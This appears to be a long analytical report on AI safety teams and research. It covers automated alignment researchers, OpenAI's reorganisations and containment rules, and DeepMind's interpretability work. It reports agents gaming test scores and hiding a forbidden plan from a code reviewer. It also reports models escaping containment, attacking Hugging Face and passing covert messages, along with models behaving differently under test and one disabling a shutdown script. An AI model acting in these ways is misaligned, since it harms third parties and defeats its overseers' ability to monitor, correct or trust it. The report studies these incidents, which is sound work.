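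There are good reasons to discount the 97%. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed a single answer and inferred the correct label from the change in score. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

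The best idea transferred to new mathematics and coding data, though another worked only on the mathematics. Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The method has therefore not yet been shown to help at the scale that matters to a lab, though they suspect they drew out the larger model's opinions badly.

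### The automated alignment researcher

The nine agents at Anthropic were a first version of the automated researcher that Superalignment had set out to build, and they came 33 months after Sutskever and Leike announced the plan. That delay is weak evidence of the closure's effect, because the agents depended on a model released in 2026, and even a well-resourced team could not have run the experiment with GPT-4.

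A larger study followed in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites the 2023 plan and reuses some of the April design, including the shared forum, but its system of tests and monitors is new. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, then saw its scores and tried again.

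The scoring resembles the 2023 measure, except that the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect one. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. The share closed by the best method ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. In all ten cases, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

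For a human baseline, 28 researchers averaging two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea.

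In the experiment closest to Superalignment's original plan, a weaker model worked on improving a stronger one, reversing the usual order. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, and it closed 65% of the measured safety gap with around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is a small-scale example of what Sutskever and Leike had proposed, one generation of AI helping to align the next. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score.

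Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the cheating produced a reported result. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that approved their code. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined agent might cheat more successfully.

Wen and colleagues chose the ten problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and they distinguish these from tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. An automated researcher that needs a reliable score cannot yet work out how to supervise a system whose work nobody can score. They hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let automated researchers work on such problems, though their own result on Sonnet 4 is a reason to keep that hope modest.

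### The grants programme

The team also funded research outside OpenAI. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, launched Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme that offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could receive $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI invited work on weak-to-strong supervision, interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty, robustness and testing, and welcomed applicants who had never worked on alignment.

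Larger projects could run for one or two years, according to UTS, an Australian university that advertised the scheme to its researchers, so many would have continued long after the team had gone. OpenAI asked recipients for a short update every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end, which protected the work from a change of plan at the company. But the recipients probably lost some of their best readers, because at least five of the 18 people OpenAI credited with creating the programme, including Leike and Sutskever, had left by August 2024.

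OpenAI does not appear to have run a second round. It later gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which was about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money created no new programme and gave the company no influence over which projects won. Because a government institute chooses the projects, they should be less affected if OpenAI closes a team, but OpenAI's own researchers also have less reason to follow the work.

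### Does knowledge move with people?

On the optimistic reading, the closure mostly relocated the research. Leike and Kirchner took the weak-to-strong problem to Anthropic, a competitor that wanted it, while Trębacz and others developed critic models at OpenAI. With the team's former work now split between two labs, neither can end all of it. This was possible because the research was published. The 2023 paper came with code and a simple measure, and Anthropic has since released its test environment and data, so a university could continue the work with small open models.

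The pessimistic reading concerns things that are harder to observe. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only the ideas that worked. The Superalignment team's failed experiments may therefore survive only in OpenAI's files and in the memories of people under confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish on the risks of AGI. Staff who stayed did not necessarily know what OpenAI had learned. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even within the company. Sharing information with outsiders also carries risks. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over its rules on handling information, in a case that they dispute (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

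Access to models is the clearest loss. The 2023 experiments covered models of many sizes, so the team could see how results changed as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Wen and colleagues' main experiments used one pair of models. People who left OpenAI could keep studying the question, but without that series of models. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute.

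For published ideas, the optimistic reading fits the record better. All three projects continued, and the longest gaps are partly due to waiting for more capable models. But the 2023 plan treated them as parts of one effort. The critics are now mainly an OpenAI product, the automated researcher is an Anthropic project, and neither company has adopted the four-year deadline. Even Izmailov, the researcher who went to a university, lists a post at Anthropic alongside the one at New York University.

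## OpenAI's later safety teams, from AGI Readiness to Preparedness

When OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, it had other groups that assessed the risks of its models or prepared for more powerful ones. It disbanded one of them, AGI Readiness, that October. In early 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team it had created in September 2024. In July 2026 it put its safety staff under a research executive, and by mid-August it had removed the head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Mission Alignment probably did little or no safety research, and OpenAI denies that it closed Preparedness, but news reports often counted these changes together as closures of safety teams.

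| Group | Dates | Size | Duties | Reason given for the change | Where the duties went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Ended October 2024 | Not stated | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | None beyond its leader's resignation | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Six or seven people | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Routine reorganisation | Other teams; its leader became chief futurist |
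| Safety teams under their own head | Merged with research in July 2026 | Not stated | Safety training and testing of models | Faster training and shorter release cycles | The same teams, under a vice president of research and safety |
| Preparedness | Announced October 2023; status disputed since July 2026 | Not stated | Assessing catastrophic risks of new models | Streamlining and closer integration, though OpenAI denies a closure | Research leaders for each risk, under the head of safety |

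### Brundage's resignation and the end of AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness. His team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready to manage increasingly powerful AI. In his announcement, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", as Obsolete quoted him, and that the rest of the world wasn't ready either. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

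Brundage wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI's reviews allowed, and he thought he would be less biased outside the industry. He had already told the company's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. According to a journalist's account, *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, when the board fired Altman in November 2023, Brundage was among the first employees to sign the letter calling for his return, so he was not a long-standing opponent of management.

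These are reasons for one person to leave, and Brundage gave no separate reason in his statement for ending the team. Its economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage was also helping Joshua Achiam transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, which was then a month old. Closing the team when Brundage left was understandable, since a small advisory group can depend heavily on its leader's standing. But OpenAI's staff had grown from about 770 to 1,700 in less than a year, so it could presumably have found a successor if it had wanted one.

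A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards. The researcher told colleagues that, with him and the team gone, pursuing the same aims from outside OpenAI would be more effective. A lab that absorbs a team into other groups can therefore lose people it had planned to keep.

### What Mission Alignment did

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati resigned as technology chief. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that the team had ended after about 16 months and that OpenAI had moved its seven employees to other teams in the preceding weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson described the change as the kind of routine reorganisation that happens in a fast-moving company.

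TechCrunch's article on the closure, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), exists in two versions that describe the team differently. In a version that another site reposted, Ropek wrote that the team focused on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which would make it an alignment research team. But Ftrain quotes the same article as describing a team "designed to communicate the company's mission to the public and to its own employees".

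The second description is almost certainly right, and TechCrunch probably corrected its text. It matches Platformer's account that OpenAI created the team to promote its mission, and OpenAI's own description of "a support function", quoted in Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. In his original announcement, Altman had given Achiam the job of working across the company to get its parts and its culture right for the mission. The name caused the confusion, since "alignment" here meant keeping a company in line with its purpose. Gizmodo guessed in *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* that the team had succeeded Superalignment, but the two teams had little in common besides the word "alignment".

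Still, Mission Alignment was probably more than a publicity office, because it was due to take over some of AGI Readiness's projects. When Mission Alignment closed, any project that had moved there needed a new team for the second time in 16 months. Achiam's next job, as chief futurist, was the closest thing to a continuation. Achiam planned to support the mission by "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond", but resigned about five months later, in early July 2026.

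### Safety and research under one vice president

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. His responsibilities included model alignment, the evaluations that Preparedness used, and rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during reinforcement learning. On 10 July 2026 WIRED reported that he was leaving after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

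In his memo, Mark Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. This fits an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing of new models from months to days. OpenAI objected to that description, but it was clear enough that testing time was shrinking. A safety team that gets a finished model a few days before release may find a serious fault and have no time to train it out. It can then ask for a delay or add a filter. A team that works with the model's trainers can catch the fault during training.

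The merger also changed who settles disagreements between safety staff and researchers, such as whether to hold back a model. Glaese is now responsible for both groups. Glaese came from alignment, but the post also carries responsibility for research results, and the next holder may come from a different field. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

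The people who knew the old arrangements were also leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who in 2025 chaired the internal committee that advises on safeguards, left in July. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed in August after less than a year. Axios also quotes a source who considered the wider executive departures a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. Even if some of those who left were weak leaders, a safety organisation with an interim head is poorly placed to preserve what its earlier leaders learned.

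### Preparedness before the dispute

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, led by Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from MIT. According to techyes' *Openai preparedness team catastrophic risks ai* (2023), the team was to assess dangers such as cyberattacks and AI's ability to deceive people, and to write a policy for developing models in light of those risks. OpenAI first published that policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches them.

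The team seldom kept a leader for long. OpenAI reassigned Mądry within its research organisation in July 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stayed about eight months. In April 2025 he announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team, because he wanted to write code again after years in management. Dylan Scandinaro took charge only in February 2026, according to famesystems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), and was out of the post within six months.

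When Candela moved, a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was already spread across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had also consolidated decisions about safeguards under its Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired. So more than a year before the alleged closure, other groups were already carrying out some of Preparedness's duties. When OpenAI appointed Scandinaro, it may have rebuilt a central team, or it may have appointed a coordinator for work that stayed where it was. Disbanding Preparedness would be a much bigger change if OpenAI had rebuilt a central team.

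### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's denial

On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity, and described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing.

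An OpenAI spokesperson replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier story and said that, as Engadget understood it, the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. Constantin added the denial to the original article without changing the existing text, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

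Both sides agree that Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness, that different senior people are responsible for different risks, and that the work continues. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although the first version of Engadget's story mentioned staff cuts. The two sides still disagree about whether these people form a team and whether the division by subject was new in July.

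Greg Brockman's comments make OpenAI's position harder to follow. The company's president said that its advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. That is a strange description if the only change was one manager's removal. Brockman may have meant the merger of safety and research. If so, both statements could be accurate, and the Financial Times may have described the merger's effect on Preparedness as a separate closure.

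The spokesperson's statement covers the three leaders but not their staff. OpenAI could show whether Preparedness is still a team by publishing a chart of who reports to whom. If the leaders' staff work together in the safety organisation and share a budget, Preparedness still exists as a team, though without its former head. If the staff belong to other groups and only the leaders report to Jain, OpenAI has absorbed the team and kept only its name.

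Either way, Jain is now the lowest-ranking person responsible for all the catastrophic risks, and Jain also runs the rest of safety. Constantin concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture", which is fair if it refers only to teams. This division matters most when an incident involves more than one kind of risk, as the Hugging Face attack did. The models were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, but they also evaded their developers' controls, which is a failure of alignment and containment. A cybersecurity leader could reasonably treat the attack as evidence of hacking ability and leave the rest to a colleague.

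The dispute also affects the popular count of closures. The four candidates since May 2024 are Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. famesystems counts Preparedness as the third safety team OpenAI has dissolved, so it must leave out one of the others. Accepting OpenAI's denial and excluding Mission Alignment leaves two, both from 2024.

### Integrated and dedicated teams

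A dedicated safety team works under its own leadership, while an integrated one sits inside the groups that build models. The best argument for integration is that safety researchers can catch problems while they are easier to fix. Many properties of a model depend on early choices, such as which examples developers train it on and which behaviour they reward. An integrated researcher can see a half-trained model start to exploit a flaw in its reward and ask a colleague to change the reward that afternoon. Someone in a separate department may hear of the problem only when the model arrives for testing, and by then a fix might mean repeating weeks of training. Integration may also ease the kind of chip shortage that held back Superalignment.

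Dedicated safety teams are supposed to be better at refusing to release risky models. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a fault that would cause a loss of 400 units, and delaying the release to fix it would cause a loss of 10. The expected loss from the fault is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the lab should wait. But a manager whose group would bear all of the loss from the delay and only a quarter of the loss from the fault would compare 10 with 5 and release the model. A reviewer outside the group doesn't have this incentive.

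The reviewer may have the opposite bias. Someone who is blamed for accidents but not for delays might hold back a model with a 0.1% chance of the same fault, where the expected damage is only 0.4. Labs can therefore reasonably leave the final decision to an executive who is responsible for both accidents and delays. The danger is that this executive hears arguments for release from many people every day, but arguments for waiting from only one subordinate.

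A dedicated team can also combine findings from different subjects and keep working on questions whose answers aren't needed for any product. AGI Readiness existed for such questions. People who train models have little use for even a good study of whether governments are ready for AGI, so integration leaves no obvious team to do one.

OpenAI's Preparedness team was dedicated but not independent. On paper, it had no power to refuse, although much of this argument assumes that OpenAI's dedicated teams did. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Preparedness team supplied evidence to that process. Mądry's reassignment also showed that management could replace the team's head at will.

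### The Columbia inquiry

NASA faced a similar organisational problem. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

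NASA's safety staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but the board found that they were passive and did not give doubts a way to reach the top. They also depended on funding from the shuttle programme, whose decisions they were meant to check. The board recommended an independent engineering authority with funding from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority would own the technical requirements and grant exceptions to them. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety organisation.

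These findings support part of each side's case. The engineers who worried about the wing knew the shuttle well, so close involvement with the hardware did help them notice the danger. But they had no way to pursue it when managers did not want to. The board's remedy kept engineers in the programme and took one power, that of waiving requirements, away from the people who had to meet the schedule.

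By this standard, OpenAI's arrangement was weak before July 2026 and is probably somewhat weaker now. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders and makes recommendations, whereas the authority proposed for NASA would make decisions. The safety teams get their budget from the organisation whose models they assess. The board's Safety and Security Committee is further from the daily pressure, and Altman left it in 2024. But a board committee relies on executives to bring it information, and at NASA the warnings stopped well below that level.

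The comparison has limits. NASA's vehicle had a design settled for decades, and its engineers could specify what a sound wing had to withstand, but nobody can write such a requirement for a model whose abilities are still unknown. The inquiry also dealt with operational safety, meaning decisions about whether a particular flight can go ahead. We can learn a lot from it about who should approve a model's release, but much less about who should study the supervision of systems that do not exist yet.

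### "Managing frontier AI risk" and the growth of safety work

OpenAI's safety work did not shrink after the reorganisation, at least not the kinds that the company describes in public. On 18 August 2026, the day of the denial, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest planned release for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

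OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest description. The company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The protections differ by stage, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. They include classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests or actions.

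| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In sealed environments | Containment and monitoring | Training without an internet connection; OpenAI's strongest models try to break out |
| Internal use | In employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment before the model leaves containment; automatic review of coding agents' risky actions |
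| Release | Among the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Outside testing of the most capable models; searches for misuse across several accounts |

The containment rules address failures that have already happened. In July, models in the Hugging Face incident wrote files to an internal software store to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate, and they reached the internet through the same store. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

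A smaller escape followed on 20 September. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

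OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop works in the shared system that runs the models, so researchers do not each have to write a stop function. This is similar to what the Columbia board wanted, because a research group cannot exempt itself by leaving one out. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in September most of the delay came after a person had begun to look into the problem. OpenAI has tried to remove that delay when a model reaches the internet, by having the monitoring system stop the job automatically.

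These measures count against the strongest version of the case for dedicated teams. The models attacked Hugging Face while Preparedness still had its own head. OpenAI stopped important training twice in the two months after Scandinaro lost the post, so refusal was still possible under the new structure. But both pauses followed escapes that the company could hardly ignore. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would pause over a worrying evaluation result that nobody outside the company had heard about, when a competitor was about to release a model.

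The new rules also keep the final judgement inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. If employees disagree about whether OpenAI should disclose an incident, the same advisory group decides. Outside assessors now provide some independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the risk document, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on site to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Unlike either kind of internal team, the outside assessors do not depend on a research manager for promotion, although they do depend on OpenAI for access.

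Nearly all of this growth is in work that has a deadline or responds to alarms: reviews before a release, monitoring of running models, and tests of containment. Such work benefits from integration and a large budget. But OpenAI says the strict containment is needed because alignment cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm during research. The company still has alignment researchers under Glaese, who may be working on that problem. However, the same executive must now divide people and chips between their slower research and the deadline-driven safety review of the next model.

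## Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

Executives decided what happened to OpenAI's safety teams, and outsiders still dispute their reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers decided for themselves in March 2025 to stop most of their research on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, and they published the experiments that had changed their minds. The team still existed in July 2026, when Neel Nanda was leading it, and five of the eight researchers who reported the March results published work from the lab that summer.

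### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model turns every word or piece of a word in a text into an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use. Many of these numbers seemed not to stand for a single idea, which made models harder to interpret. In an image model, for example, one neuron (a unit that produces a single number) responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

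An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activation into a far longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few features that remain:

features = threshold(E × activation + b)

reconstruction = D × features + c

Training sets the values of E, D, b and c, and the threshold sets weak feature activations to zero. DeepMind trained some SAEs with about 131,000 features. Training doesn't specify what each feature should mean, so researchers later look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess a label, either themselves or with a language model.

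The training process tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = |activation − reconstruction|² + λ × number of active features

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes long descriptions. Suppose one SAE describes an activation with 20 features and an error of 10, while another uses 60 features and has an error of 4. If λ is 0.1, their losses are 12 and 10, so the longer description has the lower loss. If λ is 0.2, their losses are 14 and 16, so the shorter one does. Researchers choose λ, and the loss doesn't measure which description is closer to how the model really works.

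### Hopes and investment

If the features matched the concepts a model uses, safety researchers could look for the dangerous ones. The most ambitious plan, known as enumerative safety, was to list everything a model represents and check the list for things like deception. Other researchers would have been satisfied with a partial list if it helped them debug strange behaviour or change a model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down.

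In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team spent much of that year on SAEs, designing new kinds and releasing Gemma Scope, a collection of trained SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. The release mattered to outsiders because SAEs take a lot of work up front. Researchers have to train one for each part of the model they want to study before they can examine any features.

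The team had no list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's features against, so it judged new designs mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Researchers also scored how well each feature's label predicted when it would activate, but an average of those scores can mislead. For example, an SAE might have 96,000 features that each respond to one particular pair of words, and 4,000 that nobody can interpret but that do nearly all of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, even though the labels would explain almost none of what it reconstructs.

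### The test on harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a task that people cared about for its own sake, where they could measure success and SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and made it harder with jailbreaks, passages that users add to get a model past its safety training.

The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the activation itself:

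score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers in the activation, and the weights come from training on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A high score means the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

The SAE probes applied the same kind of formula to between one and 50 features instead of the whole activation. A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training data, such as a habit of punctuation in the harmful examples, and then fail when the pattern is absent. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. Smith and colleagues therefore predicted that SAE probes would not beat the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but might well do so on unfamiliar ones.

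They tested the prediction by training each probe on one collection of prompts and then trying it on another with different sources, jailbreaks and disguises.

| | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench, a public test set | AdvBench, another public test set |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Requests that only look toxic, and an internal set of chats |
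| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a string of adversarial text | Two others |
| Harmless tasks wrapped around a harmful text | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |
| Number of examples | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for checking | 3,850 |

The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The activations came from layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

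| Classifier | Training prompts | New prompts of a familiar kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit them | Below the linear probe | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted them | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.0009 lower than on the activation | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

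The prediction failed, because the SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but lost ground on unfamiliar ones, where they should have had an advantage. The probe in the bottom row uses every feature and still does worse, so the cause is not the restriction to a few features but the information lost by the SAE. The drop of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, compared with one in 1,000.

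Smith and colleagues had worried that the comparison was unfair, because Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on ordinary text and not on conversations written by the model. They retrained some SAEs from scratch on chats and adapted others with a little extra training. Each approach closed only about half the gap.

### Doubts about the test

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its training data. While examining the features that best separated the harmful and harmless training sets, the team noticed one for question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team corrected this and other flaws before the final comparison. Since the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, the published result understates how useful the SAEs were. The team thought it could probably have found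 the same flaws by simpler means, given more time.

Smith and colleagues could not say why the sparse probes lost. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, especially as it depends on what the people labelling the data consider harmful. That would be a limit of the whole approach, because even a perfect SAE would have lost. Or the SAE may have missed some relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. It may also have had features for accidental patterns in the data that were as clear as its features for the real ones. Neither of these problems would be a limit of the whole approach.

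A reader of the post also raised a more basic objection. An SAE's features contain less information than the activation they come from, and a probe on a few features can learn only some of the rules available to a linear probe. With clean labels, the linear probe is close to the ideal tool. The SAE might have found the model's own notion of harm, which differed slightly from the one in the test sets, and scored lower as a result. The reader suggested using both tools to predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request. The objection is a good reason not to treat the result as settling whether SAEs find real concepts, but it does less to answer the team's practical question of whether to use them.

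Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought most of the value of interpretability lay in cases where nobody has the data to isolate what they want to detect. For example, a model might answer with what it believes or with what it thinks a person believes. For many questions the two answers are the same, and if people can't tell the two cases apart, they can't label examples to train a probe. OpenAI's Superalignment team was studying the same difficulty when it asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The March test measured SAEs where labels were plentiful, so it is weak evidence about their value where labels are missing. Marks had used SAEs to remove a model's reliance on gender in a classification task without labelled examples of gender, but he conceded that deleting gendered words was later found to work well too.

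### The decision to stop

The team called this experiment disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. It also considered other groups' recent reports of poor results when using SAEs to make a model forget something or to steer its behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many more datasets. Its companion summary for other researchers, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reported that SAE probes did not consistently outperform the alternatives even under difficult conditions, and that accurate reconstruction might be a poor guide to usefulness. This was not wholly independent confirmation, because two of the paper's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, belonged to the DeepMind team.

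Smith and colleagues gave the most weight to how few successes SAEs had produced. They thought no single failure proved much, since SAEs might suit some tasks and not others. But if SAEs were a large step forward, it should have been easier to find a case where they beat a simple method. The few clear wins were mostly on narrow or artificial tasks.

The DeepMind team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" while keeping SAEs as one tool among several. It would return to the research if it found an important and tractable direction or if others fixed the main faults. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The Foghorn team at Alphabet's X laboratory had judged its seawater fuel against a cost target. DeepMind's researchers set no such threshold, but they made a testable prediction and published the data when it failed. The researchers who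 announced the decision would themselves have to find new topics, so they had little to gain by exaggerating the method's faults.

### Pragmatic interpretability

The team dropped sparse autoencoders in March 2025 and announced a change of goal on 1 December. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and seven colleagues explained that they no longer aimed mainly to reverse engineer neural networks completely, which would mean explaining everything a model computes. Instead, they would choose problems they thought mattered for the safe arrival of AGI and use whatever method worked, even if it did not involve looking inside a model.

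The new approach starts with what the team calls a North Star, a goal that would make future systems safer if achieved. Since nobody can experiment on future systems, the researchers then look for a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that resembles the real one. They try the simplest methods first and invent a new one only when those fail.

The DeepMind team's main example was a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to produce a list of numbers that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better, although researchers had hoped for years that they would isolate abstract ideas of this kind. The DeepMind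 team acknowledged that the subtraction itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour, but doubted it.

A second example came from DeepMind's own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its mathematics problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations.

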